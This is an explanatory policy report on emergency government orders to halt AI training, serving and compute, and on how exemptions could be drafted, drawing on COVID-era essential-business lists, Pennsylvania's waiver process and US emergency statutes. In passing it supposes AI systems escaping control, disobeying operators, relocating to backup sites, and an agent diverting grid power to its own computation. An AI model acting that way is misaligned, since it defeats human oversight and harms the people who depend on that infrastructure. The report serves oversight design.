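# Emergency shutdown orders for AI training and compute: which operations are exempt

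## What a shutdown order can stop, and what an exemption is

An emergency AI shutdown order is a binding government instruction to stop or limit an AI activity immediately, before any full hearing. The orders and proposals of 2026 mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to take two such models offline, and members of Congress have since proposed standing powers to halt models. An exemption allows part of the activity to continue while an order is in force. For example, a hospital might keep its access to a model, or a security team might keep its servers.

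Public debate tends to use "kill switch" for all kinds of shutdown orders, which hides most of the choices involved. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers want such switches while it remains unclear who would use them, when, and what they would shut off. Exemptions depend heavily on what would be shut off, because an operation doesn't need an exemption from an order that doesn't cover it.

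### Training, serving and compute

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has a copy and enough hardware can run it. Training is the computation that sets the weights. A program runs data through the model, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats. After the first long run, developers usually keep adjusting the model so that it follows instructions or improves at particular work. This later stage is called post-training. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer requests. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that training and serving depend on.

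An order can target any of the three. A halt to training prevents the development of a more capable model but leaves finished models running. If the order halts serving instead, users lose access to the model, but the developer may continue training its successor. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats limits on training, inference and post-training as separate capacities, because the one a government needs depends on how far AI development has progressed. Once a dangerous model exists, limits on training matter less and the government has to limit serving.

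Halting compute stops training, serving and anything else running on the same machines. Barnett and colleagues still regard compute as the main point of intervention, because authorities can find, monitor and switch off large stocks of advanced chips. This works better against training than against serving. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) notes that serving a model takes far less compute than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have produced it. Open-weight models make these sites even harder to find, because anyone can download the weights. Even so, *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) argues that running these models at scale takes specialised hardware, most of which is in central clusters where governments can intervene. A true peer-to-peer network,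 which spreads the work over many owners' machines, might remove that option.

Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions, complicate shutdown further. The model in an agent produces text, and a separate program turns the text into actions such as sending an email or placing an order. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes the limits of stopping either one. If the developer stops the model, the program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If a customer shuts down the program, the model remains available to everyone else. Neither step recalls a payment or message already sent.

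### Who receives the order

How far an order reaches depends as much on who receives it as on its wording. Perez maps who controls each part of a running system, as do Colgan and colleagues, and both show control split between several firms.

| Recipient | What the recipient can stop | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, and serving on machines it controls | Copies on other people's hardware; other developers' models |
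| Cloud provider | A customer's account or rented servers | The same model on another provider's servers |
| Data-centre operator | A whole building, or particular machines in it | The same model in other buildings |
| Electricity utility | Grid supply to a site | Equipment on backup power |
| User, such as a business or public agency | Its own use of the model | Everyone else's use |

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder. Detection and voluntary disconnection come first, then the developer shuts down the model, the operator shuts down the facility, and disconnection from the network is compelled. Cutting grid electricity comes last because it is the least precise and most costly step. Existing AI law barely covers the lower half of the table. Perez surveyed forty AI-governance instruments and found binding stop requirements in only seven, and none of the instruments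 in force covers the servers, the chips or the power supply.

An emergency shutdown order can do more damage and achieve less if it goes to the wrong recipient. Suppose three tenants share a data centre. One company serves a model that has begun to help criminals break into computer networks, another serves a model that reads medical scans, and a hospital group keeps patient records on ordinary servers, with no AI involved. If the government orders the first company to stop serving its model, that model goes offline everywhere the company runs it, and the other two tenants are unaffected. If the government instead orders the operator to close the data centre, all three tenants' operations there stop, but the dangerous model keeps running at the company's other sites.

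A government may still need to close a data centre when the developer refuses to act or has lost control of the system, but it then has to account for the building's other users. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that emergency power cuts harm outsiders if the data centre also houses important non-AI computing, and therefore recommends keeping AI and non-AI machines apart. A narrower option is to unplug particular chips or servers and check the result with cameras or inspections. In the invented case, patient records need an exemption only if the order is against the building rather than the model.

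### Five methods of exemption

Legislators and officials have five ways to let something continue. They differ mainly in who decides, and when.

A **scope exclusion** is a limit in the law itself that puts some operators, models or uses entirely outside the shutdown power. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill to let the Secretary of Homeland Security order models shut down, has several. It would cover only companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from AI, and only systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It would also exclude companies that offer a system solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. Such exclusions cause no delay in an emergency, but they can leave out dangerous systems, since a company with little revenue may still run a very capable model.

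A **class exemption** lets a whole category of operations, such as hospitals, continue despite an order that would otherwise bind them. It is quick because nobody has to apply, but it can be unclear who is covered. A hospital clearly is, but the firm that runs its appointment software may not be. A **named list** avoids that problem by identifying each exempt organisation in the order or an annex. However, the drafters have to know in advance who depends on the system, and they will forget someone. A **waiver** gives permission to one applicant after a case-by-case decision. It fits the facts best but takes the longest, so it poorly suits an order that takes effect within hours.

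The last method is a **transition period**, time to move off a system before the order takes full effect. It can be very short. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing, as Perez recounts. Ordinary legislation can allow much longer. Vietnam's AI law gives existing systems twelve months to comply, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance. This grace period applies only to the new legal duties, so in an emergency the state authority may still request the suspension of a system that it judges to pose a risk of serious harm.

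A transition period helps users only if they have a fallback, meaning an older model, another supplier or a manual process that takes over when a model stops. A fallback is not an exemption, because the suspended system still stops, but it can make an exemption unnecessary. When writing the rules on shutdown capability, the Secretary would have to consider, under the AI Kill Switch Act, a step that moves dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version.

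### Operators, facilities, models, users and uses

With each method, the order must also specify what is exempt. It can exempt an operator, so that everything the company does may continue, or a facility, so that everything inside one building may continue. It can exempt a model, so that an older version stays available to all customers while the newest goes offline. It can exempt a user, so that a hospital, for example, keeps the suspended model while other customers lose it. It can also exempt a use, such as reading medical scans, regardless of who does it. An exemption can combine these. For example, "Hospitals may go on using the model to read scans for thirty days" is a class exemption tied to a user and a use, with a transition period.

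A narrower exemption requires the company carrying out the order to make finer distinctions. The company needs only a name or an address to exempt an operator or a facility. Distinguishing between models is also feasible. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a graded set of stops for companies that serve models: slowing access, suspending one customer, retiring one model version with notice, or closing the whole platform. It found partial versions of these procedures at Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

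Separating users is harder because the company must know whether each user qualifies for the exemption. The Commerce Department's June order barred only foreign nationals, but Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that it affected everyone because Anthropic could not separate US users from the rest. An account name may well show that a customer is a hospital, but it will not show the citizenship of the person using the account.

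Uses are the hardest to separate. Finding a flaw in software is the first step in both repairing it and attacking it, and the two requests can look identical. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend a "use pattern", so they would need to be able to recognise one. Barnett and colleagues raise an equivalent option for chips, which is to permit some verified workloads and block the others instead of switching the chips off entirely. In July 2025 they graded both software controls and controls built into the hardware as low in technological readiness, their grade for techniques without a functional prototype. Operators may therefore not yet be able to comply with an order that shuts down a data centre and exempts only certain computations inside it.

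### Two reasons to exempt

Most public discussion of exemptions concerns outside users who depend on the service. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* quotes Gary Barlet, a security executive at Illumio, who warns that suddenly losing a model could disrupt workflows overnight. Darren Guccione, an executive at Keeper Security, expects smaller companies to suffer most because they are more likely to rely on the same few frontier models. The case for exempting such users depends on how a shutdown would affect them and the people they serve.

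The other reason is that some work has to continue for the halt to be safe. Perez gives an example from the railways. In 2013, firefighters in Quebec put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down its locomotive, following railway instructions. The locomotive had been supplying the air brakes that helped hold the train in place. As the pressure leaked away, the train rolled downhill into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where the derailment and fire killed forty-seven people.

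OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, a section of the US federal statute on workplace safety, lets a court bar people from a dangerous site. The court's order must exempt people needed to remove the danger, to keep a continuous process able to resume, or to stop operations "in a safe and orderly manner".

For an AI model the corresponding work is fairly easy to list:

- Guards and security staff have to protect the weights, since a thief who copied them during the shutdown could run the model out of the order's reach.
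- Someone has to keep the logs, the records of what the system did. Perez notes that an abrupt power cut may destroy or corrupt them.
- Cooling must run for as long as any of the equipment does.
- Investigators need access to the machines, and may need to run the model again in isolation to find out what went wrong.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company under a shutdown order to preserve the weights and telemetry (the data a system reports about its own operation). This duty implies that the company may keep some storage running and some staff working.

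The two reasons lead to different exemptions. Dependent users need the model to keep answering requests until they have moved to a fallback. Guarding weights and keeping logs don't require the model to answer requests, but they must continue for as long as the halt lasts. A developer could abuse an exemption for safe shutdown by describing a good deal of ordinary research as investigation, so the exemption probably has to name the permitted tasks rather than refer to safety in general.

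### The more essential the users, the harder the choice

Exempting essential users is often the obvious answer when a closure order is aimed at a building. The hospital's records in the invented case, for example, pose no danger to anyone. The decision is harder when the essential user depends on the dangerous system itself. A model that helps to run hospitals or power grids does great harm if it stops without warning, and The Indian Express (2026) lists disruption to power grids and finance among the objections to abrupt shutdowns. But an exemption would keep the model running in places where it can do more harm than almost anywhere else if it malfunctions or escapes control.

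The AI Kill Switch Act counts a system disobeying its operator in a setting related to critical infrastructure as a loss of control that can justify a shutdown order. Critical infrastructure means the systems that a government has classed as vital to security, the economy or public health. The bill also requires the Secretary, when writing the rules on shutdown capability, to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt this infrastructure. It does not rank one consideration above the other.

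How bad the conflict is depends largely on what fallback is available. Perez imagines an agent that allocates a country's electricity and diverts power to its own computation, shutting down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Leaving the agent in place prolongs the shortage, but even after a halt, the plants need days to recover and the population has no other supply in the meantime.

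## Essential businesses in 2020 and critical infrastructure in the United States today

March 2020 was the last time American governments had to write exemptions quickly for orders that affected almost everyone. States were closing workplaces to slow the spread of COVID-19 and had a few days to decide which businesses could stay open. Most started from a federal list of essential workers, which drew on an older classification of critical infrastructure. Officials drafting an emergency AI order at short notice would probably start from one of these two lists.

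### The federal list of essential workers

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, published its list on 19 March 2020. The first version had fourteen headings, including healthcare, energy, and communications and information technology. *COVID-19 Business Waiver Request Program* (2021), the Pennsylvania Department of the Auditor General's audit of the state's closures, counted 130 short entries under those headings.

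CISA listed workers rather than companies because the immediate problem was getting people to control rooms and hospitals despite stay-at-home orders. The list had no legal force. CISA's director introduced a later version in *Advisory Memorandum on Ensuring Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers' Ability to Work* (Easterly, 2021). The attached guidance told states and companies to add or remove categories at their own discretion and described the list as deliberately "overly inclusive". A broad list made sense in a pandemic because an unnecessary engineer at work added slightly to the spread of infection, while a missing one might have left a town without water.

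Data-centre operators were on CISA's list of essential workers from the start, as CircleID's *Data Center Operators Are Essential Critical Infrastructure Workers Amid COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) pointed out. The entry covered operators "for all industries", regardless of what their computers were doing. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reproduced the job titles, which include system administrators, cooling and electrical engineers, security staff, and software and hardware engineers. A related entry covered suppliers of equipment and software to critical infrastructure, including chip makers and research and development. CISA's reason was that most of the economy relies on technology, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates IT Employees' Essential Status*. The agency also counted people who respond to cyberattacks as essential.

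### How states turned advice into orders

By 13 April 2020, forty-three states had stay-at-home orders. Nine used CISA's list unchanged, twenty-one used a modified version and thirteen wrote their own, according to a tally by the consultancy MultiState Associates. The Pennsylvania Department of the Auditor General reprinted the tally but could not vouch for its accuracy. In the thirty states that used the list, a governor's order turned CISA's advice to officials into a class exemption that determined who could lawfully go to work.

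On 19 March 2020, Pennsylvania Governor Tom Wolf ordered every place of business that was not "life-sustaining" to close at once, although employees could still work from home. The order came with a table of 306 industry groups, half of which were allowed to open. The governor's staff took the groups from the North American Industry Classification System, a set of codes that federal agencies use for economic statistics.

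The codes gave each business a yes or no answer, unlike CISA's looser entries. But a code describes what a company mainly sells and does not show who depends on it. Companies also choose their own codes. The state soon had to add notes to the table, some of which referred readers back to CISA's list. In the copy that Mercer County posted that spring, aerospace factories had to close unless they were doing defence or transport work that CISA's guidance covered. Chip factories could open, but factories that assembled computers could not.

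By the end of May, the Governor's Office had issued ten versions of the table and fifteen versions of the accompanying questions and answers. The auditors concluded that Pennsylvania's rules closed more businesses than CISA's guidance would have, but they could not say how many more because the two sets of categories did not match.

### Pennsylvania's waivers

A business marked "no" could apply for a waiver. The Department of Community and Economic Development, which normally promotes business in the state, expected between a few hundred and a few thousand requests. It received 42,380 between 20 March and 3 April, about one for every 300 residents.

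The department granted 7,492 applications (18 per cent) and refused 17,077 (40 per cent). It told another 14,168 applicants (33 per cent) that they had not needed to apply, because the table already allowed them to open. Nearly all the rest received a letter setting out the rules for their industry. The auditors thought the large number of unnecessary applications probably meant that the guidance had confused businesses. The department's call centre, which grew from five people to ninety-five at its peak, took more than 36,000 calls and emails.

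As many as sixty-three reviewers worked on the applications in a single day, without formal training. They were told to refuse if in doubt, and applicants marked "no" had to keep their premises closed while they waited. The department set no deadline for answers and did not require reviewers to record their reasons. For 80 per cent of applications, it did not ask the business to confirm that its statements were true. Applications with certain key words, such as those related to medicine, food or defence, were reviewed first. The auditors found that these key words also often led to approvals that looked questionable.

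The auditors then checked a sample of 150 waiver applications. The final answers looked reasonable in 103 cases and questionable in 45, and two businesses never received one. Of 80 applications from nine industries that the state generally kept closed, only 15 had initial answers consistent with those given to similar businesses. Simonton's *Auditor General* (2020) reported, at an earlier stage of the audit, that the department had changed its answers to more than 500 businesses. In *DCED Waiver Process for COVID Business Shutdown Flawed* (Pennsylvania Department of the Auditor General, 2021), Auditor General Timothy DeFoor called the process "hastily assembled on the fly, unevenly administered".

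The auditors traced many of these faults to officials' haste in building the system. Officials carrying out an AI order would probably repeat them unless the government had written the form and the criteria beforehand. Refused applicants in Pennsylvania could often keep working from home, but a hospital that lost access to a model would have to do without it while waiting for a decision, unless it had a fallback.

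### *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf*

Several businesses and an estate agent challenged the closure order in the Pennsylvania Supreme Court. The challengers included a golf course and the campaign committee of Danny DeVito, a candidate for the state legislature, not the actor. On 13 April 2020, the majority rejected every claim in *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf*. Three holdings in Justice Donohue's majority opinion are relevant to exemptions.

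The challengers argued that the governor should have heard them before putting them on the closed list. Donohue held that he could not, because hearing every affected business would have delayed the order by weeks, months or even years. Businesses still had a right to some procedure afterwards, even in an emergency, but the waiver process satisfied that right although it was entirely in writing. By then the state had more than 34,000 applications, and the court thought full hearings with witnesses would be impossible.

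The court held that the state owed no compensation. The order protected public health and took away the use of the premises only temporarily. Donohue relied partly on a federal case in which a town had closed a flea market for five months because of unexploded artillery shells on the site.

Refused applicants also had no right to appeal to a court. Department staff reviewed the applications, but the governor and the health secretary formally made the decisions, and neither counts as an administrative agency under the state constitution. Donohue acknowledged that the process lacked transparency but did not find that this made it unconstitutional. Chief Justice Thomas Saylor partly dissented because he was concerned about the lack of judicial review, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf*. On 6 May, the US Supreme Court refused to suspend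 the order.

The ruling does not bind federal officials or other states' courts, but a government defending an emergency AI order would probably make similar arguments. Those arguments would be weaker if the halt had no clear end. The majority stressed that the closure was temporary, because the governor's emergency declaration expired after ninety days unless renewed, and vaccines, immunity and testing were expected to end the crisis. An order to keep a model offline until someone shows that it is safe could last indefinitely.

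The court also called the word "waiver" a misnomer, since businesses used the process to argue that Pennsylvania had misclassified them rather than to seek an exception for inessential businesses. They could argue either that they were critical infrastructure or that a life-sustaining business needed their goods or services. A hospital asking to keep a suspended model might instead accept that the model is dangerous but argue that losing it would be worse. Pennsylvania's procedure offers little guidance on how to weigh that argument.

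### The sixteen sectors

The classification behind CISA's list is older than the pandemic. A 2001 statute defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. The definition is still in force, as the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains. Presidents have divided this infrastructure into sectors by directive. CISA names sixteen:

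- chemicals
- commercial facilities
- communications
- critical manufacturing
- dams
- the defence industrial base
- emergency services
- energy
- financial services
- food and agriculture
- government facilities
- healthcare and public health
- information technology
- nuclear reactors, materials and waste
- transportation systems
- water and wastewater

The current directive is National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which President Biden issued in April 2024 to replace one from 2013. A president can therefore add a sector without Congress. NSM-22 makes the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for the system, acting through CISA's director, according to a briefing posted by the Federation of American Scientists. Each sector also has a lead agency, called its sector risk management agency.

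Each sector is very broad, and the government has struggled to decide which assets in it matter most. According to the Congressional Research Service, a national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 after officials asked the states for nominations. The entries included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear power plants. San Francisco entered its light-rail system as one asset, while New York entered subway stations one by one.

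Congress responded in 2007 by requiring a shorter, classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for the nation or a region. Officials assess nominations by the deaths, economic loss, length of evacuation and damage to national security that a failure would cause. In May 2021 the list had 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top category. CISA and others told government auditors that the list was of little use, and some states had declined to take part. NSM-22 has since directed CISA to keep a non-public list of "systemically important entities", organisations whose failure could spread widely.

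Neither list would work well as the named list in an AI order. Officials compiled them to decide what to protect, so a listing shows that an asset's failure would be serious, but not whether the asset needs any particular AI model. Secrecy would also be a problem, because a company carrying out an order has to know which customers are exempt.

### What designation does in law

Designation as critical infrastructure has limited legal effect. Most of the system consists of voluntary partnerships in which the government shares threat information and offers free security services. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA in the Driver's Seat Over Critical Infrastructure*, NSM-22 acknowledged that voluntary measures had not achieved enough and called for mandatory minimum requirements. The same article describes the sector agencies as non-regulatory, though some of them regulate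 under other statutes. British and EU law, by contrast, imposes binding duties on essential services.

The broadest duty tied to the sectors has not yet taken effect. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require covered organisations to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA estimates that more than 300,000 organisations will be covered. In *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*, Brown, Brown and White (2026) still counted sixteen sectors and wrote in September that they expected final rules that autumn.

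In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security ended the legal framework under which companies and officials had discussed infrastructure risks in confidence. President Trump then issued an executive order giving states and local governments more responsibility for preparedness. A year later, the Congressional Research Service reported that a replacement framework was under consideration but had not appeared. A federal official drawing up exemptions in late 2026 may therefore have fewer established ways to ask companies what they depend on.

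None of these rules gives a designated company a right to stay open when a government orders it to close. In 2020, governors' orders gave companies permission to stay open, and CISA's list only determined which companies received it. An AI order that exempted "critical infrastructure" would likewise give that classification a legal effect it was not designed to have, and companies unsure whether they qualified would have a strong reason to claim that they did.

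### Where frontier AI falls

AI is not a critical infrastructure sector of its own, though parts of the industry fall within existing sectors. SC Media's commentary *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, which discusses OpenAI's July 2026 security incident, says the federal government had still not designated it.

Data centres fit best under information technology, the heading under which CISA listed their operators in 2020. But the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), a think-tank report, finds that AI data centres fall under several sectors with different lead agencies. Developers also fit best under information technology, since they write software and run online services, though this classification is uncertain. Brown and colleagues describe sector definitions as inconsistent and overlapping, and the draft reporting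 rules cover anyone "involved with" certain functions in some sectors but only owners and operators in others.

A model could qualify separately, because the statute covers virtual systems as well as physical ones. The test is what would happen if the model were lost, so it could become critical infrastructure simply because enough customers came to depend on it. A model that many hospitals or banks could not work without might qualify, while one used mainly to write marketing copy would not.

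AI used inside another sector is the easiest to classify. A hospital's scan-reading software is part of the hospital's operations, so it belongs to healthcare, whoever built the model. The American Security Project says that 60 per cent of US critical-infrastructure operators have adopted AI and that agents manage complex tasks in nearly every sector. An order that suspended a frontier model but exempted critical infrastructure might therefore leave much of the model's business use untouched.

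### Proposals to designate AI facilities

The American Security Project wants the president to make AI data centres the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector by amending or replacing NSM-22. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, would go further by designating the whole AI industry, including frontier models and specialised hardware, and putting CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* summarises that proposal.

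A 2025 House bill, the Securing Reliable Power for Advanced Technologies Act (H.R. 5927), would extend the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industrial supply, to designated AI projects. The bill calls these projects "critical artificial intelligence infrastructure" and sets a threshold of 50 megawatts. The American Security Project presents the bill as an alternative to presidential action but prefers the threshold in Executive Order 14318, a 2025 order on data-centre permits that applies from 100 megawatts of new demand.

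Supporters mainly want to protect AI from attack and accident. No federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on a data centre, and no general federal rule requires background checks on the staff of AI data centres. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Americans for Responsible Innovation adds that a few companies hold most of the frontier models and computing power, so one successful attack could affect many industries.

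The objections to designation are mostly practical. The Commerce and Treasury Departments already have large roles in AI policy, so choosing a lead agency could be difficult. SC Media's commentary favours designation but warns against using it as a "regulatory hammer" that slows the deployment of useful systems. Brown and colleagues' account of the reporting rules suggests that companies near the edge of a sector may have to comply with several overlapping regimes. There is also a case for working instead to make each component of infrastructure less critical, for example by adding backups, an approach the Congressional Research Service describes.

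Designating AI data centres as critical infrastructure would both help and hinder an emergency shutdown. The American Security Project wants sector agencies to map how data centres, water and power depend on one another. If the map also covered the hospitals and utilities that use each data centre, officials could see whom a closure would hurt. Incident reports within 72 hours would also give them earlier warning. But the stated aim of designation is "continuity of compute", meaning that AI data centres keep running through any disruption, so the lead agency would be trying to keep a facility open while another part of the government tried to close it. The think tank also recommends redundancy. Spare capacity in another region would give hospitals a fallback, but if the dangerous model could move there automatically, closing one building would do little to stop it.

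A megawatt threshold would be a particularly poor basis for exemptions because it measures only size. The largest AI sites include the training clusters that a halt to training would target first, while a modest data centre serving a hospital network could easily fall below 50 megawatts. Using the bill's definition as a list of what must stay on would therefore exempt those clusters and could leave out the hospital network's data centre.

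### Applying the 2020 wording to AI

The 2020 lists exempted essential businesses from orders meant to limit the danger of people gathering. A data centre needs few staff for the service it provides, so exempting it added little to that danger. An AI shutdown order targets what the machines are doing, so exempting the people who run them may allow the dangerous activity to continue.

CISA's phrase "for all industries" covers nearly everyone at a cluster where a developer is training its next frontier model. If an order to stop training adopted the 2020 list unchanged, the developer could argue that its software and hardware engineers were free to continue the run. The entry would work better if the drafters split it, exempting the staff needed for a safe halt but requiring a specific reason before the engineers who run the training job could continue.

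From 1 April 2020, Pennsylvania allowed golf courses to stay open only for grounds maintenance. A shutdown order could treat training clusters the same way, allowing staff to keep the site secure and the equipment cool but not to run training. The order would have to name the responsible parties, because several companies may share the work. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* explains that draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology divides security in a shared AI data centre among the operator, the tenants and the model's owner. The draft is voluntary for private companies.

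Under Pennsylvania's 2020 industry codes, a frontier developer could plausibly have described itself in four ways. According to Mercer County's copy of the state's table, whether it could stay open would have depended on which description it used.

| Industry group | Code | Could its premises open? | Why a developer might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software publishers | 5112 | No | It sells access to software |
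| Data processing and hosting | 5182 | Yes | It serves models from its own computers |
| Computer systems design | 5415 | No | It builds AI systems for customers |
| Scientific research and development | 5417 | Yes | It trains and studies new models |

An article on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles, confirms that the first version of the table allowed data processing and hosting services to continue. Since companies pick their own codes, a developer facing closure would presumably describe itself as a host or a research laboratory. Hosting and research are the activities an order against serving or training would be meant to stop.

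A hospital's AI service seems to fit the 2020 lists much better, since CISA's healthcare entries include doctors, hospital IT staff and outside suppliers such as imaging firms. But the exemption would apply to the hospital and its staff, while the order would probably go to the developer. If the developer stopped serving the model, the hospital would lose access despite its exemption. To prevent this, the order would have to explicitly allow or require the developer to keep serving hospitals.

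Pennsylvania's waivers offer a partial precedent, since a supplier could qualify by showing that a life-sustaining business needed what it sold. Each waiver covered only the operations and location listed in the application. An equivalent AI waiver would let a developer serve one model to named hospitals from one site. Pennsylvania also let exempt hospitals open but prohibited elective procedures. An AI order could likewise let a hospital use a suspended model for emergency scans but not for billing. The hospital would have to enforce that limit itself if the developer could not tell the two uses apart.

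A consumer chatbot has the weakest claim to be essential, yet the data-centre entry would cover the people who keep it running. Pennsylvania's table might have closed the company's offices while allowing the servers to stay on as a hosting service, which would have kept the chatbot available. An AI order could exclude the chatbot from the exemption by exempting specific users and uses instead of all data centres. This is simplest when the chatbot and the hospital service run as separate products. If both use the same model on the same machines, the developer has to cut off consumers without interrupting the hospital, and an exemption for the whole data centre gives it no reason to do so.

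## What a US president could already order under existing emergency statutes

No US statute gives the president a general power to shut down AI models. Several older laws let presidents block foreign transactions, redirect industrial supplies or close communications facilities, and a president who wanted to halt a model quickly would probably rely on one of them. Export controls and emergency powers over electricity are separate systems. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concluded that existing laws could not support a full licensing regime for frontier AI. A single emergency order needs less legal support, but what it could cover and exempt would depend on the law behind it.

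### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), enacted in 1977, is the basis of most US economic sanctions. To use it, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from abroad and declare a national emergency. The president may then block, prohibit or otherwise control dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

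These two conditions make IEEPA awkward to use against a domestic developer. A Chinese company's account with an American cloud provider clearly involves a foreign interest. An American developer serving an American hospital from its own machines may not involve one, although the words "any interest" are broad and government lawyers might point to foreign shareholders. The lawyers would also have to explain why an American model that had escaped its developer's control was a foreign threat.

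A president cannot use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to block personal communications that transfer nothing of value, ordinary travel, or the import and export of information and "informational materials" in any format. The act also protects donations of food, clothing and medicine, unless the president makes certain findings. In 2020, two federal judges suspended the Commerce Department's restrictions on TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, largely because of the protection for informational materials.

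It is unclear whether that protection covers a frontier model. The model's answers are often text, which looks like information, but the developer is also selling a computing service. The exemption also doesn't depend on how badly a user needs the model, so a foreign newspaper's writing assistant might qualify more easily than a foreign hospital's drug-dosing system. It doesn't protect information that certain national-security export controls restrict. The June 2026 order to Anthropic relied on export-control law, which Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered a plausible authority.

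In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA does not include imposing tariffs. The ruling is less of a problem for a shutdown order, which would rely on the words "prevent or prohibit", because the court gave prohibiting transactions as an example of what the act allows. The court also declined to define the outer limits of "regulate". The ruling would be a greater problem for an exemption that a developer had to pay for, since the fee might look like a tax.

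Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear wording from Congress before reading a statute to grant a power of vast economic importance. They rejected an exception for emergencies. The other three justices in the majority thought ordinary interpretation was enough, so no majority held that the doctrine applies to emergency statutes. A nationwide halt to training would be more vulnerable to this objection than a ban on one model.

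An IEEPA order could last a long time. Roberts noted that dozens of emergencies declared under the act were still in force, including the first, which dates from the Iranian hostage crisis. However, officials can soften an order at any time by issuing general licences, which work as class exemptions, or specific licences, which work as waivers.

### Foreign technology in American supply chains

The Commerce Department has separate rules on foreign information technology, based on IEEPA and a 2019 executive order. They cover products and services from companies that a foreign adversary such as China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. If a transaction creates an undue risk, the department can prohibit it or impose conditions.

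These rules could affect American users of a Chinese model, or an American data centre that depends on Chinese equipment. They are a poor basis for stopping an American company's own model unless the department can identify a foreign component or supplier that creates the risk. According to the law firm Jones Walker, Congress also designed the Pentagon's separate supply-chain power, which covers its own purchases, to deal with foreign adversaries.

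The department's 2024 ban on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, shows how it might write exemptions. It announced the ban on 20 June, stopped new sales from 20 July and let Kaspersky keep updating existing customers' software until 29 September to give them time to find alternatives. It also exempted training and some advisory services that were purely informational. Officials chose these terms themselves. A similar grace period would matter more for AI, because antivirus software stays on the customer's computer after the updates stop, while customers would immediately lose access to a model served from the developer's machines.

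### Redirecting compute under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, gives the president power over domestic industry without a declared emergency. The president must find that an order would promote the "national defense", which the act defines broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Congress had most recently extended the act through September 2026. An order issued after that month would need a further extension.

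Presidents regularly use the Defense Production Act to give some contracts priority over others. A company must fill these "rated" orders before its ordinary ones, and orders rated DX before those rated DO. The government could use a rated order to get access to a developer's model or a cloud provider's chips before other customers. A large enough order could fill a cluster and displace a training run. But the chips would still be running, and the developer could resume training elsewhere. Priority orders are therefore better suited to obtaining compute than to shutting it down.

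The act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions seem necessary. Bullock and colleagues describe two ways to use this power to restrict frontier AI. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its licensing conditions, or it could order the remaining companies to put other work ahead of dangerous models. They considered such a use of the act unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. However, the president may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if it is scarce and essential to national defence. Advanced chips might meet that test, but the government would really be withholding them because of the danger rather than a shortage.

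In *Executive Orders on AI*, a Mercatus Center paper, Mehra (2025) argues that the Defense Production Act exists to secure goods that national defence needs, and that AI is not in short supply. Bullock and colleagues reject the related claim that a production statute cannot support safety rules. They argue that safety testing is part of manufacturing any sophisticated product. Their argument supports compulsory testing better than it supports a halt, because a halt produces nothing. Rozenshtein, writing about the Pentagon's threat to use the act against Anthropic, thinks that orders become harder to defend the further they go beyond priority access to existing products.

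The act may be more useful for keeping a service running. During the pandemic, President Trump designated meat-processing plants critical infrastructure and invoked the act to direct them to stay open. Mehra objects that a meat shortage was too limited to threaten national defence, and the same objection might apply to a hospital losing access to a model. But if the order stood, the developer would have to keep serving the hospital, whereas most exemptions would merely allow it to. The current regulations usually let a company refuse a rated order for a service it does not perform, but a developer could hardly use that excuse to drop an existing hospital contract.

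### The 1942 order closing gold mines

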